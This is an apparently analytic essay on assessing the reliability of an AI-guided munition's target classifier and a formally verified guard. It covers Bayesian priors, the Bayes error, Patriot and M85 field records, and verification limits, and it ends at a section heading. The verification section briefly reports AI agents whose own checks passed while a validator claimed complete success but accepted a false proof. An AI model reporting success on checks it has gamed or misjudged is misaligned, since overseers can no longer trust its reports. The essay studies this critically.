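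The Bayes error also counts false and missed engagements together, though the army cares more about one than the other. Suppose that one demand in 10,000 shows a netted vehicle that is equally likely to be a tank or a tractor, and that every other image is clear. The Bayes error is 1 in 20,000 whether or not the munition attacks netted vehicles. If it attacks all of them, every error is a false engagement, and if it attacks none, every error is a missed tank. The ε for false engagements therefore depends on how many tanks the army is willing to miss. Salako and Muhammad allow for this by giving each type of error its own floor.

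### What a non-zero floor costs

Moving the favourable part of the prior from zero to ε changes the survival formula. With probability P the munition's pfd is ε, and otherwise it is some unknown q. After n failure-free tests, the probability of surviving m further demands is

R = [P(1 − ε)ⁿ⁺ᵐ + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Take m = n, divide the top and bottom by (1 − ε)ⁿ, and write y for [(1 − q)/(1 − ε)]ⁿ. The formula becomes

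R = (1 − ε)ᵐ × [P + (1 − P)y²] / [P + (1 − P)y]

The fraction is the one from the earlier derivation with y in place of x, so its minimum is again 2√P/(1 + √P), at y = √P/(1 + √P). This y is never more than one half, which means that the worst q is always greater than ε, as it should be if ε is the lowest achievable pfd. The worst-case survival probability is therefore

R = (1 − ε)ᵐ × 2√P/(1 + √P)

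When m and n differ, the same steps give (1 − ε)ᵐ times the earlier worst case. The table uses P = 90%.

| Pfd at which the assessor puts the 90% | Worst-case chance of surviving 1,000 demands after 1,000 tests | Worst-case chance of surviving 10,000 demands after 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 88% | 36% |
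| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | below 0.01% |

More tests cannot remove the factor (1 − ε)ᵐ, because it applies even to a munition that is certain to have the favourable pfd. The worst case therefore falls towards zero as the service life grows, whereas with perfection it falls towards P. For the fleet's 10,000 demands, keeping the loss to about one percentage point requires an ε of about 1 in a million, which counts as quasi-perfection for that fleet.

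As long as the tests produce no failures, an assessor who is 90% confident that the pfd is at most ε gets the same result, because the worst prior puts all of that confidence at ε. A developer therefore gains nothing at this stage by arguing that the estimation and approximation errors are exactly zero.

The stronger statement helps only after a failure. If the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is exactly 1 in 10,000, a single failure in 1,000 tests lowers the worst-case chance of surviving 1,000 demands from 88% to 71%. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000, the same failure lowers that chance to zero. To benefit, the assessor has to know the value of ε, not just an upper limit for it.

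### Estimating the floor

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies how to estimate the Bayes error when there are two classes. If an image has a 70% chance of showing a tank, the best classifier answers "tank" and has a 30% chance of being wrong. The Bayes error is the average of this chance of being wrong over all images. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers ask many people to label each image and use the proportions of their answers as estimates.

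Ushio and colleagues apply the method to 10,000 small photographs from a standard test set, CIFAR-10, which they divide into animals and everything else. With about 50 labels per photograph, the method underestimates the Bayes error on average, and they prove that the shortfall is at most 0.00276. The best earlier bound was 0.557. But the new bound is still more than five times the error rate of a neural network that misclassifies 0.05% of the same photographs. It is also about 2,800 times the ε of 1 in a million that the fleet needs, and an underestimate makes the munition look safer than it is.

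The labels can also make the Bayes error look too high. When researchers used these answers directly, the estimated Bayes error was higher than the network's actual error rate, although no classifier can do better than the true Bayes error. People had labelled the photographs after they were shrunk, when the contents were harder to recognise, whereas the dataset's own labels were in effect assigned before shrinking. Ushio and colleagues correct for this with a method that only requires the images to be ranked correctly by how likely they are to show an animal. However, the method's guaranteed accuracy improves with the cube root of the number of images, so ten times the accuracy may take a thousand times as many images.

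The shrunken photographs also show that the Bayes error is a property of the images, not of the objects in them. A sharper camera, a lower flight path or an added heat sensor could separate tanks from tractors that look identical in the present images. Fog would make them harder to tell apart, so an assessor cannot apply an ε estimated in clear weather to a foggy month. A claim of true perfection would hold in both conditions if its environment included fog.

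An upper limit for ε is easier to find in principle, because the error rate of any classifier on the same images provides one. But to show with 95% confidence that ε is at most 1 in 100,000, some classifier would have to handle about 300,000 demands without an error, and the prior was meant to make a test campaign of that size unnecessary.

### When the image does not show the target's status

The law of war forbids attacking people who have surrendered, but a camera may not show that they have. Suppose that one candidate object in 1,000 is a tank whose crew has just surrendered by radio. The tank looks the same as before, so any munition that attacks tanks on sight will attack it. The munition's pfd is therefore at least 1 in 1,000, and the fleet should expect about ten such attacks in 10,000 demands, even if the network recognises every tank perfectly. Holding fire on doubtful images worked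 for camouflage nets because they were rare, but here every image of a tank is doubtful. A better camera would not help either, so the munition would need another source of information, such as a radio link to someone who knows about the surrender.

When there is a visible sign, the developer needs a rule for interpreting it. A soldier with raised arms may be surrendering or signalling to others, and a crew standing beside a tank may have abandoned it or stopped to repair it. Rueß and Burton use "semantic gap" for a difference between the behaviour people intend and what they specify. One cause they list is handing machines decisions that would otherwise rest on human intuition or ethical judgement.

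The running example, an automatic emergency brake, is much easier to specify than surrender, because engineers can describe the dangerous situations by the positions and movements of the vehicles. Surrender depends on what a person intends and on how others ought to interpret it. Until lawyers and commanders agree on how to classify the doubtful cases, an assessor cannot say which attacks were failures, so neither perfection nor the Bayes error has a definite meaning. Collecting more labels would measure how much the labellers disagree but would not settle who is right.

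### When an enemy chooses the inputs

If a munition were perfect over a stated range of demands, an enemy could not make it fail by choosing which demands in that range it faced, because perfection does not depend on how often each demand occurs.

A positive ε offers no such protection, because it is an average over the operational profile. Suppose the munition attacks netted vehicles, which make up one candidate object in 10,000 in testing, and half of them are tractors. The army should expect one false engagement in every 20,000 demands, or 0.5 over the fleet's life. If the enemy then puts nets over tanks and farmers' tractors in equal numbers until one object in 100 has a net, the expected number rises to 50. The network is unchanged, and it may still classify those images as well as any classifier could.

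An enemy can also go outside the stated range. Both the pfd and the generalisation error weight each input by its frequency in use, so an input that never occurs, such as a paint pattern nobody has yet put on a tractor, contributes nothing, however badly the network would handle it. A claim of perfection meant to hold against an enemy has to cover every image the enemy could produce, which makes its environment far harder to define than "farmland in winter".

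### Perfection for a narrower requirement

An assessor can be much more confident that the munition meets the requirement never to dive on anything outside its assigned area. Bertolino and Strigini also consider a claim above 90% plausible when it concerns only dangerous failures, the program can cause them in few and well-understood ways, and engineers have rigorously excluded each one. The area requirement comes close to meeting these conditions. A developer can write it as a list of map coordinates, and a short program, or a guard that blocks the network's proposed attack, can check it without knowing what is in the picture.

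The claim still has to cover more than the program. Littlewood and Rushby apply their assessments to the whole design of a system. They warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure, citing a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for filtering out false spikes in the readings of the plane's angle to the airflow. Similarly, if jamming shifts the munition's estimated position by two kilometres, even a flawless area check will allow an attack on the wrong village. The developer could limit the claim to conditions in which the position error stays below, say, 50 metres, and shrink the area by that margin. The assessor would then need evidence about how often those conditions hold.

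If the assessor can defend a 90% probability of perfection for this requirement, the top row of the table applies. The worst-case chance that the fleet completes its service life without an attack outside the area is then 99%, but tractors inside the area are no safer than before.

### Is a low failure rate enough?

A developer could answer that the army never asked for perfection. The Department of Defense requires only that unintended engagements stay at acceptable levels, and soldiers make mistakes too. Salako and Zhao take this approach to driverless cars, where the goal is to be "safe enough". They reuse the example of a car whose makers aim for a hundredth of the human fatality rate, with an assumed floor of one fatal event in a thousand trillion miles. This argument does not depend on perfection, and the floor is too low to matter.

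The developer is right about what the mission needs. If the army accepts an average of one false engagement over the fleet's life, a pfd of 1 in 10,000 is enough, and a Bayes error of 1 in 100,000 would not rule that out. The 36% in the table is the chance of no false engagement at all, so it would then be irrelevant.

The prior is hard to justify. The argument from simplicity supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of zero but gives no reason to believe in a pfd of 1 in 10,000, so the developer needs evidence about rates, and most of that comes from testing or use. The pfd is also an average, so a munition could have a very low pfd and still attack one rare kind of ambulance every time it encounters one.

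A belief in a low rate is also more vulnerable to doubts about whether the tests were independent. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who thinks the outcomes may be strongly correlated, perhaps because every test was easy. As failure-free tests accumulate, so long a run becomes unlikely even for a munition with a very low pfd, but it remains just as likely if the tests were easy. In the worst case, the assessor eventually becomes less confident that the munition meets the required pfd.

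If perfection is possible, it explains a long run of tests without failure as well as strong correlation does, and the assessor's confidence keeps rising as the run grows. For an assessor who begins 70% sure that a reactor protection system has no faults and gives strong correlation a 10% chance, the formula limits that confidence to 87.5%. The munition's assessor cannot defend a belief in perfection, and so needs separate evidence that the tests were hard enough to reveal the network's errors.

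## Service history of fielded weapons

The munition's assessor needs evidence from conditions hard enough to expose the network's errors, and service history is an obvious source. If the munition had examined 30,000 objects in combat without a false engagement, the developer would want those demands to count as 30,000 failure-free tests in the formulas.

### What "proven in use" means

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets a designer use a component that was not developed to the standard if the component is "proven in use". According to *Proven in use*, a glossary entry by the consultancy exida, this requires enough operating hours, a revision history, a fault-reporting system and field failure data. An assessor should be able to tell from these whether the product has systematic design faults, which every copy shares.

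The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". The user's data must separate safe failures from dangerous ones, and the new application must be "clearly comparable" to the old one. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not...* adds that the designer has to support the claim with analysis and testing if the conditions of use differ in any way.

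IEC 61508 is looser about software. In an essay on the RVS website, Peter Ladkin imagines a control program that has run for half a million hours without error, and whose owner then moves it to hardware with new peripheral chips and drivers. He objects that the standard's software part requires only "sufficiently similar" use. The 2010 edition is still the published one, although voting on part of its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3*. A draft of the new software part, hosted by the British standards body BSI, introduces classes of software technology for artificial intelligence but leaves the details to separate documents.

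For the munition, the argument assumes that the fielded function is the same as the one under assessment, that its demands come from the same operational profile, that somebody notices and records its failures, and that the exposure is large enough to support the claim.

### The function must be the same

Weapons often change before they build up a long service record. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, entered service in the early 1980s. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, describes how successive upgrades turned Patriot's crews from operators into supervisors of an automatic system. Successes from the early years are therefore only partly evidence about the reliability of the upgraded system.

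The munition's network could change much faster. If the developer retrains it every month, no version has more than a month of service. Salako and Muhammad suggest logging the software version and the full input with each decision, which would let an assessor count only the demands that the current version handled. The assessor could also use part of the earlier record if they believed the new version was no worse than the old one, but that belief would need its own evidence.

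Removing a human supervisor also changes the function. Suppose the army has used the same network for years in a drone whose operator approves every attack. Whenever the network proposed attacking a tractor and the operator refused, the army recorded no false engagement. The munition has no operator, so its assessor needs to count those refusals as failures. Patriot shows the danger of relying on operators to catch errors without checking that they do. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified objects it tracked, and Hawley reports that those responsible assumed operators would compensate but never tested this.

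One remedy is shadow mode, which Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) describe in *CUBICS* as a way to collect field data on learned components. The component makes its decisions as usual, but they have no effect on safety. The army could fly the munition with its attack function disabled, record which objects it would have attacked and recover it afterwards. The demands would be real, although an enemy has less reason to deceive a munition that never attacks.

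### Patriot's friendly traffic in 2003

Even an unchanged weapon can fail more often when its surroundings change. The Patriot missile system tracks objects by radar and classifies them by programmed rules. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

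Both losses began with a classification error. Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that attacks radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry found that the rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The Tornado met them when it began its descent towards its base. Its identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's radio query, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

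The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's largely automatic procedures a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. The procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but there were only nine missile engagements, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were errors. That 18% rate alarmed the Army, but it amounts to about one error per 20,500 sorties. Because some 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft, the board put the number of possible observations in the millions, so the error rate per observation was roughly one in a million or lower.

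A classifier with such a low error rate could still shoot down two aircraft in a month because there were so many friendly sorties. If only one friendly sortie had accompanied each of the nine missiles, the same rate per sortie would have given 0.0004 expected false engagements instead of two. The record of a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby could therefore have contained no false engagements.

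Patriot had made misclassifications in tests, but its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged crews to trust it. Hawley notes that developers did not fully correct these errors and that information about them did not reach operator training. A later test of software meant to fix the problems of 2003 still produced similar errors far too often.

### A long test record that did not carry over

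The M85 is a 300-gram Israeli bomblet. An artillery shell scatters 49 of them over a target. Each should explode on impact, and a self-destruct mechanism should set it off if the impact fuze does not. The M85 contains no software, but it is a rare case in which a weapon's performance in a large trial can be compared with its performance in combat. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) made this comparison in *M85* by surveying strike sites in southern Lebanon.

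| Setting | Share of bomblets that failed to explode |
|---|---|
| British planning assumption, Iraq 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian trial, 2006 | 1.11% (104 of 9,408) |
| Same trial, strongest propellant charge | 1.47% |
| Three sites in southern Lebanon, 2006 | at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

Chance cannot explain this gap. If bomblets fail independently, 104 duds in 9,408 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 1.3% for the failure rate under trial conditions. Firing another 100,000 bomblets on the same range would have narrowed that interval but would not have moved it towards 10%.

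The trial took place on hard, flat gravel, where the impact fuze works well, so only 35 self-destruct mechanisms had to act. Nine of them failed. On soft or overgrown ground, many more bomblets would have depended on that mechanism. But the ground in Lebanon was also mostly hard, so ground conditions cannot be the whole explanation. Israeli guns could also fire a stronger charge than the Norwegian ones, which spins the bomblets faster and puts more stress on their parts.

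The figures from Lebanon come from sites where clearance teams had reported finding duds, so they are not an average for the whole war. King and colleagues reached firm figures for only three of the six sites they studied in detail. Another clearance organisation estimated a dud rate of 1.5% to 3% at a different site and recommended a more thorough search. However, King and colleagues left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the rates. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) maintains that no newer bomblet meaningfully changes the study's conclusions, though the organisation campaigns against these weapons.

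A tenfold gap between trials and combat would invalidate the munition's reliability claim. If its trials supported a pfd of 1 in 100,000 but its pfd in combat were 1 in 10,000, the fleet's chance of completing 10,000 demands without a false engagement would drop from 90% to 37%. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for a neural network, but the M85 trial shows that a large sample does not make up for testing in the wrong conditions.

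### Carrying a record into new conditions

The developer can answer that no two campaigns are identical, and that discarding every old record would waste evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to count part of a record. In its example, a driverless car has completed one winter in a city and will now drive there in summer with the same software. Adverse scenarios, such as rain and poor visibility, make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer.

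Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider an assessor who wants to show that a car's failure probability per scenario in summer is at most 1 in 1,000. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the probability is at most 1 in 10,000 in winter, 80% confident of the same limit in summer, and 90% confident that the summer value is no higher than the winter one. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported worst-case confidence in the 1-in-1,000 claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. By their calculation, those 1,000 scenarios can replace about 120 in summer, and further winter driving adds progressively less.

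These figures look too favourable, because the following prior satisfies all three statements and gives lower ones.

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | the same as in winter |

Updating this prior on the 200 summer scenarios gives 82.7% confidence, and adding the 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to 84.7%. With 10,000 winter scenarios it falls to about 76%, because a failure-free run that long favours a car that never fails in winter over one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and under this prior the former is too unreliable in summer. The reported guarantee therefore seems to need a further condition, and the ratio of 1,000 to 120 is better read as an illustration than as a conversion rate. An assessor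 might reasonably argue that a car that never fails in winter will also do well in summer, but that is a fourth statement and needs its own support.

For a weapon, the assessor must also compare the old and new conditions separately for each kind of error. The Defense Science Board noted that the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. An assessor could have argued from this that Patriot would miss no more missiles than before. But that argument would not have applied to false engagements, which depended on friendly aircraft, their routes and their transponders.

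### Someone has to notice the failures

The army can record a false engagement only if it finds out what the munition hit. The attack destroys the munition's camera, and the wreck may lie in enemy territory. Even a close inspection of a burnt-out tank may not show whether its crew had surrendered. Missed engagements are even harder to count, because nobody looks for the tanks that the munition did not attack.

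Suppose the army would learn of a fraction d of all false engagements. If the pfd is p, each demand adds a failure to the record with probability dp, so the chance of a clean record after n demands is

(1 − dp)ⁿ

For small p this is almost the same as (1 − p)ᵈⁿ, so n demands count as only dn. If the army would learn of one false engagement in five, 30,000 apparently clean demands count as 6,000, and the upper limit they support on p with 95% confidence is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. For an assessor who began with a 50% probability of perfection, the worst-case chance of surviving another 10,000 demands falls from 92% to 77%. If nobody can justify a lower limit above zero for d, the record can't support any limit on p.

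The developer could have a second drone film one attack in five, chosen at random, and pay for a thorough investigation of each filmed attack. The army would then know that d is at least one in five, provided the investigators can always establish what the target was.

The history of the Patriot missile system suggests that service records often cannot provide evidence for the prior. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher et al., 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well the system worked in 1991, in which two MIT scientists criticized its performance and two official Army studies were on the other side. One failure was beyond doubt. The Register (2004) quotes a government report that found a software problem had kept the battery at Dhahran from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 Americans.

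The Tornado investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements, yet the official accounts differ. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot's classification rules. The Ministry said the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The Defense Science Board said data on such incidents are often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

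### Records that leave out the type of error

In Salako and Muhammad's example of a driverless car's safety monitor, it took a thousand times as many correct decisions to offset one error when the log recorded the error's type and the assessor could set a lower bound on each error rate.

The difference comes from how easily an accurate monitor could have made the error. In the worst case for the unspecified error, the accurate monitor errs about once in 9 billion decisions, and the error rate of a monitor that just misses the claimed target is less than 1% higher. Both are about equally likely to have made one error of some kind, so the error hardly changes the assessor's view of which monitor is in the car.

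If the log shows a false positive, the assessor has to allow for an accurate monitor whose errors are nearly all false negatives. Its false positives could be as rare as the floor permits, 1 in a thousand trillion decisions. Such a monitor is about 100,000 times less likely to have made the recorded error than the monitor assumed in the worst case for an error of unspecified type, and offsetting that difference takes trillions of correct decisions. An assessor who sees only the total number of errors does not consider this possibility.

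With two errors, confidence calculated from the total alone is also higher than the lowest value across the three possible combinations of error types. As long as the record contains no errors, not knowing the types makes no difference, and all of Salako and Muhammad's analyses require the same number of correct decisions.

Their calculations assume that someone has correctly established what the monitor should have done each time. This is difficult even for cars. When a monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it. Assessing a munition is simpler because the assessor only has to establish what the object was, but much of the evidence may have burned.

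### The record has to be long enough

Each munition flies only once, so the army can add to the service record only by using up its stock. If half of the 500 munitions have flown without a false engagement, the record contains 5,000 clean demands, and another 5,000 demands remain. With a 50% prior probability of perfection, the worst-case chance that the remaining munitions also make no false engagements is again 83%.

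A service history would have to be far larger to replace the prior. By the classical method, 90% confidence in a pfd of at most 1 in 100,000 requires about 230,000 demands without failure, or the complete service lives of 23 such fleets. Several armies could pool their records, but their terrain, enemies and reporting habits would differ. Records of the developer's other products are evidence about its methods, not about this network. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce field testing for driver assistance and automated driving and found none that could fully replace it.

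Waymo's driverless cars have the kind of service record that the munition lacks. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars return from each trip with their data, other people usually report crashes that injure someone, and no enemy is trying to make the cars fail.

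Injury crashes are common enough in this record to compare, but its total mileage is still slightly below the 275 million fatality-free miles that the classical method requires for a claim about deaths. The record also gives little assurance about unusual situations. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure.

### What changes when a network recognises the target

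A service record is also less relevant to a weapon that uses a different kind of sensor or classifier. The Harpy drone finds radar transmitters by their signals, so its successes are no evidence that a camera and neural network can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

When a rule-based classifier fails, engineers can read the rule. The Tornado inquiry identified the criteria the aircraft had met and concluded that they should have been much tighter. Nobody can inspect a neural network this way to find out which other objects it would misclassify as a tank. Its developer can retrain it on the images that caused a failure, but this may change how it classifies images it previously classified correctly.

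Small changes in appearance can also affect performance more than a pooled service record suggests. Herd and colleagues tested a trained object detector on driving photographs and counted how many of the people pictured it detected.

| Conditions | People in the photographs | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
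| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The overall figure barely reflects the result in fog because so few of the photographs show fog. Twenty-two people are also too few for a firm estimate. Herd and colleagues recommend keeping a separate record for each combination of conditions to show such gaps, but splitting the record leaves much less evidence in each category. If 1% of the munition's 30,000 clean demands took place in fog, the assessor has only 300 for that condition, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 100 on the probability of failure. The categories also have to capture what affects the network, and an army may not think to record a new paint pattern or unusual mud.

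AI-guided drones already in combat could supply a closer match, but no figures comparing their combat results with their trial results appear to be public, even for Russia's V2U. A published hit rate would not be enough, because it would count strikes on wrong targets, such as a tractor, as hits and would leave out the objects that the drone ignored.

Suppose the whole fleet completes its 10,000 demands with no known false engagement, and the developer offers this record in support of a second batch. Taken at face value, the record supports an upper limit on the pfd of about 1 in 3,300 with 95% confidence. If only half of the demands resembled the next campaign, and the army would have learned of only one false engagement in five, the record is equivalent to about 1,000 demands and the limit rises to about 1 in 330. That is far above the 1 in 100,000 that the army needs. The record would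 still make it unlikely that the munition is very bad, which is useful to an assessor who has other grounds for expecting a low pfd.

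## Formal verification of conventional components and guards

Formal verification can give an assessor stronger grounds for a prior than a service record does, but only for software whose task someone can write down exactly. The munition's neural network does not meet this condition, but much of the ordinary code around it does, especially a guard, a simple, separately built component that can block an attack the network proposes. The guard considered here allows an attack only if the target is inside the assigned area, the time limit has not passed and nobody has sent an abort signal.

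### What a proof establishes

A formal proof shows that a mathematical model of a program has a specified property for every input that meets stated assumptions. If the guard receives a target's position as two 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible positions, and a computer testing a billion a second would need 585 years to get through them. A proof covers them all at once using the logic of the comparisons in the code.

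Engineers usually write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program with a small core that checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make this work much cheaper, because the core rejects an invalid proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. Earlier proofs took a lot of work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel that isolates the other programs on a computer from one another. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the seL4 proof at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of C code. At that rate, a guard of 200 lines would take about half a person-year, which a weapons programme could afford even without AI.

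The US defence research agency DARPA, in its HACMS programme, tested seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a military helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional attackers started with control of one compartment of the computer's software but could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. This is good evidence that the compartments held, but it does not give a failure rate, because one team's attacks over a limited period are not a random sample of demands.

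A valid proof does not by itself make the guard perfect, with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of exactly zero. Littlewood and Rushby treat a proof only as evidence for perfection, since the specification, the written property, may itself be wrong. The assessor needs four further premises:

- The specification captures everything the army requires of the guard.
- The model matches the real processor, the compiled code and the conditions of use.
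- The proof tools accept only valid proofs.
- The unverified code around the guard does not undermine it.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

A simple definition can contain a serious mistake. For an area with straight sides and no inward corners, a point is inside if it lies on the inner side of every edge. If an upload fails and leaves the list of edges empty, no edge rules any point out, so every point on Earth counts as inside. A guard built to this definition would pass its proof and allow an attack anywhere.

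Researchers have found many mistakes of this kind in collections of specifications used to test AI systems that write programs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 80 exercises whose reference specifications have a problem. In one, a condition meant for all cases applied to none, so an empty answer satisfied it. In another, an "or" in place of an "and" removed the requirement that the answer be the longest.

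*Vero* (2026) reports 38 defects in 9 of 43 software projects. The auditors looked for specifications that the reference program violated, that no program could satisfy, or that contradicted one another. This search would miss the fault involving the empty list of edges, because the definition is consistent and a working program can satisfy it.

The 9 in 43 figure shows that a specification can be wrong even when it is written in formal language. An assessor should not read it as the chance that a guard's specification is wrong, because a weapon's guard would have a specification of perhaps a page, which several people could study for weeks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to getting specifications and models right. Their company sells verification, but the other evidence supports their claim.

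Somebody other than the guard's developer has to check the specification. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote validators, which are programs that check other programs' answers. In each reported case, separate checks caught mistakes in an agent's work after the agent's own checks had passed. One validator reported complete success although its rules accepted a false proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures: an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into each.

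### The machine and the code around the proof

A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler correctly translates the source into machine instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years feeding random programs to compilers and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

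CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its translation steps preserve the meaning of the program. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes a study that tested CompCert and other C compilers. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study that had not been found to generate incorrect code, after about six years of processor time spent testing it. Its optimisation steps had none of the bugs that the researchers found in the optimisation steps of every other compiler they tested.

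Random programs are not a sample of guard software, so those six years of testing cannot be used to calculate a pfd. The comparison is still persuasive because the same method found errors in every unverified compiler tested.

Formally verified systems have failed because of bugs in parts that their proofs did not cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. According to a passage from the study quoted in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the layer connecting verified code to the rest of the computer. More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the verified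 protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

The guard likewise depends on unverified code, which reads the satellite receiver, converts the coordinates and passes the guard's decision to the fuze. If that code swaps latitude and longitude, the guard will work correctly but check the wrong point.

Engineers can narrow these gaps by proving properties of the compiled code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) does this for xv6, a small operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, was written largely by AI, and still assumes that a model of the processor, memory and connected devices is right.

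In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the compiled code behind the Signal messaging app. Nobody has to read their 6.5 million lines of proof, because a computer checked them. The proof also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules whose correctness the computer did not check, roughly three times as many lines as seL4's C code. A guard with three simple rules should need a far shorter specification, although the rules describing its processor would be just as long.

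### What the 123-library project proved

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent project. The company and its partner Theorem used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

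Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on vast numbers of varied inputs to look for crashes. It automatically converted them into statements about every possible input up to a size limit, and Claude then proved those statements. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET, and Anthropic notes that some had gone undetected for years. The worst-case priors allow for programs like those libraries, which passed a great many tests and were still imperfect.

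EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs assume a model of the Linux operating system and the RISC-V processor family. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

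A guard must finish without crashing, but proving this is far from enough, because a guard that approved every attack would also finish without crashing. The assessor needs a proof that the guard gives the right answer. OpenNET reports another result that is closer to this, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove, so the 123 successes are not a success rate.

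### What probability of perfection this supports

The assessor can derive a probability from the four premises by estimating the chance that each is false. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of those four chances, whether or not the premises are related.

| Premise | Illustrative doubt |
|---|---|
| The specification captures the requirement | 5% |
| The model matches the machine and the conditions of use | 2% |
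| The proof tools are sound | 0.5% |
| The surrounding code does not undermine the guard | 2.5% |
| Sum | 10% |

With these figures, the guard has at least a 90% probability of perfection. Nobody has measured the individual doubts, but the evidence supports their ranking. The verified parts of CompCert and of the distributed systems held up under long searches for bugs, while specifications and surrounding code failed repeatedly.

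Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed component. They also admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, and they use the most cautious end of the range in their own example.

To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of guards verified in a certain way are perfect, an assessor would need 29 such guards, all known to be perfect. No such collection exists, so a 90% prior probability that this guard is perfect has to rest on an argument about its specification, machine and surroundings. A prior of 90% seems defensible for a few hundred lines of code with an independently reviewed specification and a proof about the compiled program. A prior of 99.99% does not seem defensible, because it would require that at most one such specification in 10,000 be wrong.

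### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

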